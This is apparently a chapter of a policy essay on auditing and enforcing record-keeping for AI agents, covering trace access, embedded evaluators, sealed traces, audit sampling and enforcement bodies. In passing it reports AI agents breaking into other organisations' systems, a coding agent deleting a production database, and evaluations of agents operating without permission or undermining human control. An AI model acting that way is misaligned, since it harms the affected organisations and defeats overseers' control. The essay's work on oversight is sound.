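A regulator starting today would find little safety information about AI agents in public documents. For their 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, about 56%. They found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents, and no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight categories.

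Agents sold to businesses had the widest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Business agents are also the most likely to update records in the background, so the public knows least about the agents most like the pump scheduler. Twelve of the 30 agents either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

The researchers used only public material, so a company with an empty entry may still test or log its product. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. Their evidence supports this conclusion for disclosure, but readers cannot judge from it how good the products' private records are.

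### Why model developers withhold raw traces

Leading providers hide their models' reasoning to protect intellectual property and limit leaks, according to a paper quoted in Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026). More specifically, Davies and Bearman write that rivals could train their own models on the traces, and that a model sometimes includes dangerous information in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer.

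The first worry is that a rival could use millions of traces, which show each step a strong model took on a problem, to teach a weaker model to work the same way. A single trace about a pump would teach it almost nothing. The second worry is that a trace could contain a passage that would help a poisoner, but that passage is much less dangerous when the reader is a vetted investigator. Both worries are good reasons not to publish traces or send them to every customer, but poor reasons to refuse an investigator who needs a few traces and will read them under supervision.

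### Access for outside evaluators

Davies and Bearman would give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers, evaluators working inside the companies, and independent verification organisations that would check developers' claims from outside. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces when doing so is proportionate to a specific safety question.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a precedent by giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. METR was assessing whether agents inside the companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. Under the terms set out in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report.

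METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Companies could also redact information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. The pilot shows that developers can share raw traces without disaster. It is unsuitable as a model for enforcement, because a company under inspection should not be able to end the inspection.

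Another arrangement puts the evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

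The terms vary considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether monitors could detect reasoning about undermining human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

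Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This term is valuable in any such agreement, because a report of no problems means little if readers don't know what the evaluators were allowed to examine.

Companies and evaluators find it harder to agree on publication than on access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The parties were discussing whether company staff should watch evaluators at work, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies. Another person told Reuters that what a company considers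 crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

One solution is to let evaluators read the secret material and publish their reasoning without it. METR has done this on a small scale. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on private evidence.

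Another problem is that companies pay and choose their own evaluators, which creates conflicts of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A law could remove both conflicts by charging every large developer a fee and having a public body assign the evaluators.

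### Opening one trace after an accident

None of these evaluators would help the investigator at the water utility. They study how models behave in general, while she needs one trace from one Tuesday afternoon. A sealed record would suit her better, and the encrypted reasoning that providers already send to customers could supply most of it:

1. When the agent finishes a task, the utility stores the encrypted trace with the rest of its audit trail.
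2. The model developer keeps the means to decrypt it for a period fixed by law.
3. After a serious accident, a regulator or court orders the developer to open the traces from the relevant hours.
4. The investigator reads them in a secure room. She publishes what they show about the accident and leaves out anything dangerous or commercially sensitive.

The developer could not discard a damaging trace unnoticed, because the utility would hold the encrypted copy. Investigators would open so few traces that developers would have little reason to make them look better.

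The scheme has drawbacks. The encryption might not keep the utility from reading its supplier's secrets, since the researchers quoted by Schneier found a way around the protection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used. Developers would have to keep old decryption keys safe, and a thief who obtained both the keys and the stored text could read everything. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their prompts, and they would have to accept an exception. The order would also have to be enforceable against a developer in another country. Still, the scheme would burden developers much less than handing raw traces to every customer, and it would provide the evidence when somebody needs it.

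### Certification and replay

Records are useful only if they are complete, and an operator has several reasons to let them lapse. An outside examiner could check the system before the operator switches it on, take samples while it runs, and investigate after something goes wrong.

Before the agent is used, a certifier could test whether the gateway is its only way to control the pumps, whether every test command appears in the log, whether dangerous commands wait for approval and whether the stop control works. Nannini and colleagues recommend that a company begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The certifier needs the same inventory because she cannot test connections she doesn't know about.

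Many companies in the AI Agent Index hold certificates for general security standards such as SOC 2, a common outside audit of how a company protects its customers' data. A buyer can learn from a SOC 2 report that a company controls access to its servers, but not whether its agent waits before deleting a database. HubSpot holds a general security certificate and also hired a firm to attack its agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

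A certificate also describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. The developer may replace the model a month later, or the utility may connect the agent to another pump. An operator could even cheat by using a careful configuration for the certifier and a looser one for daily work. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

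Replaying real tasks makes this kind of cheating harder. An examiner picks a stored task at random, loads its prompt into a copy of the system with simulated pumps, and runs it again. The model may use different words or choose a different plan, but the surrounding software should behave the same way every time. If the agent again asks to stop Pump 3, the gateway should again hold the command. If the gateway lets the command through, either the rules have changed since Tuesday or the original record is wrong.

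### How many actions should an auditor check?

To find actions missing from the audit trail, an auditor has to draw her sample from another record, such as a pump controller's memory or a bank statement, and check whether each action in the sample appears in the trail.

Suppose the operator failed to log 1% of its agent's actions. Each random check then has a 99% chance of picking a logged action, so the chance that n checks all do is 0.99ⁿ. With 100 checks, the auditor has about a 37% chance of finding no missing actions. With 299 checks, that chance falls to just under 5%.

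| Share of actions missing from the log | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

An auditor needs to make about 299 checks whether the agent took 100,000 actions last year or 100 million, so the size of the company hardly matters. At ten minutes per check, the work takes about 50 hours, which any business whose agent does much worth auditing can afford.

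Even if all 299 sampled actions are in the log, the auditor can be only 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all actions are missing. For the company with 100 million actions, that could still leave about a million unlogged. The method is also weak against deliberate concealment. If an operator removes one embarrassing record out of 100,000, a sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including that action.

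An auditor should sample only where a person has to make a judgment, such as whether an approval request described the danger fairly. Software can compare two complete lists without sampling. The auditor should still check every one of the rarest and most dangerous actions. If a pump controller recorded 31 shutdowns in October, the auditor can look at all 31.

The model developer's invoice is another useful outside record. If the developer billed the utility for 40,000 model calls and the audit trail records only 37,000, something at the utility made the other 3,000. The source may be an engineer's harmless experiment or an agent that nobody registered.

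### Refusing agents that keep no records

Platforms and websites could enforce part of the duty by turning away agents that do not meet it, but they first have to recognise an agent. ChatGPT Agent adds a digital signature to every web request, so a website can confirm where the request came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent in their index that did this, and six identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself.

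A signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that the sender keeps a log. To check that, a bank or cloud company would need to consult a register of operators that had passed an audit. A bank could then refuse a payment instruction from an unregistered operator's agent within milliseconds, much faster than any regulator could act.

Suppliers can also write conditions into their agreements. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

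A platform could use the rule for its own ends. For example, an online shop that sells its own shopping assistant could block a rival's and blame missing logs. A law that relied on platforms would therefore need published criteria and a quick appeal to somebody independent.

### Private and foreign agents

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on their own computers. The developers of seven of the 30 indexed agents have also published the agent software. An operator that runs an agent this way can delete the logging code, and no provider holds the trace or can cut off the model. This makes a dishonest operator much harder to catch, though an honest one can comply more fully because it has the raw reasoning that customers of OpenAI or Anthropic never see.

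The best place to enforce the duty against private agents is the system they act on. A pump controller can refuse any command that did not come through the utility's gateway, whichever model wrote it. This works less well when an agent uses a person's ordinary account, because a bank, for example, sees only the customer's correct password. Criminals will not keep honest logs, so the duty cannot replace ordinary security.

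Foreign agents raise a similar difficulty. If the utility hired a company abroad to schedule its pumps, a local inspector could not walk into that company's office and might never collect a fine. She could still inspect the utility. The law could forbid the utility to connect any agent, foreign or domestic, unless the log stays on the utility's own gateway and the supplier has agreed to open sealed traces after an accident. Such a rule would not cover a foreign agent that breaks in from outside, as the agents at Hugging Face did. The victim's own log may then be the only record that local investigators can obtain.

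### Gaps in coverage and compliance on paper

A company may keep excellent records of the agents it knows about but have no records of others. Davies and Bearman note that outsiders testing monitoring systems, including OpenAI's internal one, have found gaps in what those systems cover. Anthropic says it has extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of its internal agent use and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. If a leading developer needs such controls for its own staff, an ordinary business probably has agents its managers have forgotten.

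Auditors can look for AI agents by checking credentials such as passwords, since an agent needs one to change anything. In the finance company studied in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, agents ran under service accounts with far more power than their tasks required. Routine access reviews found permissions that no one could justify, because the company's rules assumed that every account belonged to an employee with a job description. A complete list of credentials, each with a named owner and purpose, would be a better starting point for an audit than a list of agents supplied by the company.

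Regulators also need enough inspectors. Suppose an agency oversees 2,000 operators and spends 50 hours a year sampling each one's records. That is 100,000 hours, or full-time work for about 60 inspectors. If it inspects one operator in ten each year, six inspectors are enough, but the penalties have to be higher. In the earlier example, good records cost the utility $3,000 a year. With a 10% chance of inspection, an operator that considers only money will keep them only if the penalty for having none is above $30,000.

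Regulators may find it harder to hire skilled inspectors than to secure funding. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* argues that real enforcement is lacking if the only experts able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies. A regulator should not demand every log from every operator, because that would overwhelm a small staff and create a collection of data that thieves would want to steal. Instead, operators can keep their own records and hand over the ones an inspector selects.

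When inspectors are scarce, they tend to rely on documents. An operator could satisfy them with a logging policy, a diagram of its gateway and a certificate, even if its supervisors approve everything. A better standard would measure performance. For example, the regulator might require the operator, without warning, to reconstruct nine out of ten randomly chosen actions within two working days. An operator could still prepare for that test, but the easiest way would be to keep usable records.

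### Who should do the checking?

| Enforcer | Main power | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Inspects operators and sets licence conditions | Logs and checkpoints in fields such as water or banking | Few AI specialists, and no reach into unregulated businesses |
| General AI authority | Deals directly with model developers | Raw traces and common technical standards | Little knowledge of particular equipment |
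| Insurer | Raises the price of cover or refuses it | Operators that bear their own losses | Little claims history for agents |
| Court | Orders disclosure and awards damages | Serious accidents with known victims | Acts slowly, and only after the harm |
| Customer | Refuses to buy | Large businesses buying agents | No protection for outsiders |

A sector regulator is the natural choice to enforce requirements for logs and checkpoints. A water inspector would ask how long Pump 3 takes to restart, which an AI specialist might not think to ask, and she may already have the right to enter the station. But many agents work outside regulated sectors such as banking and power, including the coding agent that deleted a company's production database.

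Only a general authority is likely to have enough expertise and influence to deal with the model developers. It would need compulsory powers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company voluntarily gave government testers in both countries access to its systems at several stages of development. The testers' feedback improved the company's defences. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute. UK AISI has since tested a later Anthropic model, but an authority that relies on voluntary access cannot guarantee the public that every model will be tested.

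A general authority should also work in the open. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the US government planned to show its framework for evaluating advanced models only to the companies taking part. A utility could not comply with a record-keeping rule it was not allowed to read, and the residents could not tell whether anyone had broken it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

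Insurers could help enforce the duty, but only with some kinds of cover. In the earlier example, good records left the utility's expected payout to residents unchanged, so a liability insurer would have no reason to offer a discount for them. An insurer that paid the full $1 million after any outage, whoever was at fault, would save $5,000 a year because the records halve the 1% risk of an outage. That insurer could cut the premium by $4,000, which is more than the records cost.

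Courts can compel both the utility and the model developer to produce evidence if it still exists, so the law could require all four parties to stop deleting relevant records as soon as one of them reports a serious accident. Customers can act earlier than a court by refusing to buy an agent without proper logs, and large customers often have enough influence to insist on them. The people in the upper part of the town didn't have this option because they weren't the ones buying the agent.

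The pump case would need at least two of these enforcers to cooperate. The water regulator would take the log and the approval request from the utility, find that they did not explain why the agent ignored the work on Pump 1, and ask the AI authority to have the trace opened. If the two agencies had not agreed beforehand on who may read the trace and how soon, the investigator could wait a long time to see it.
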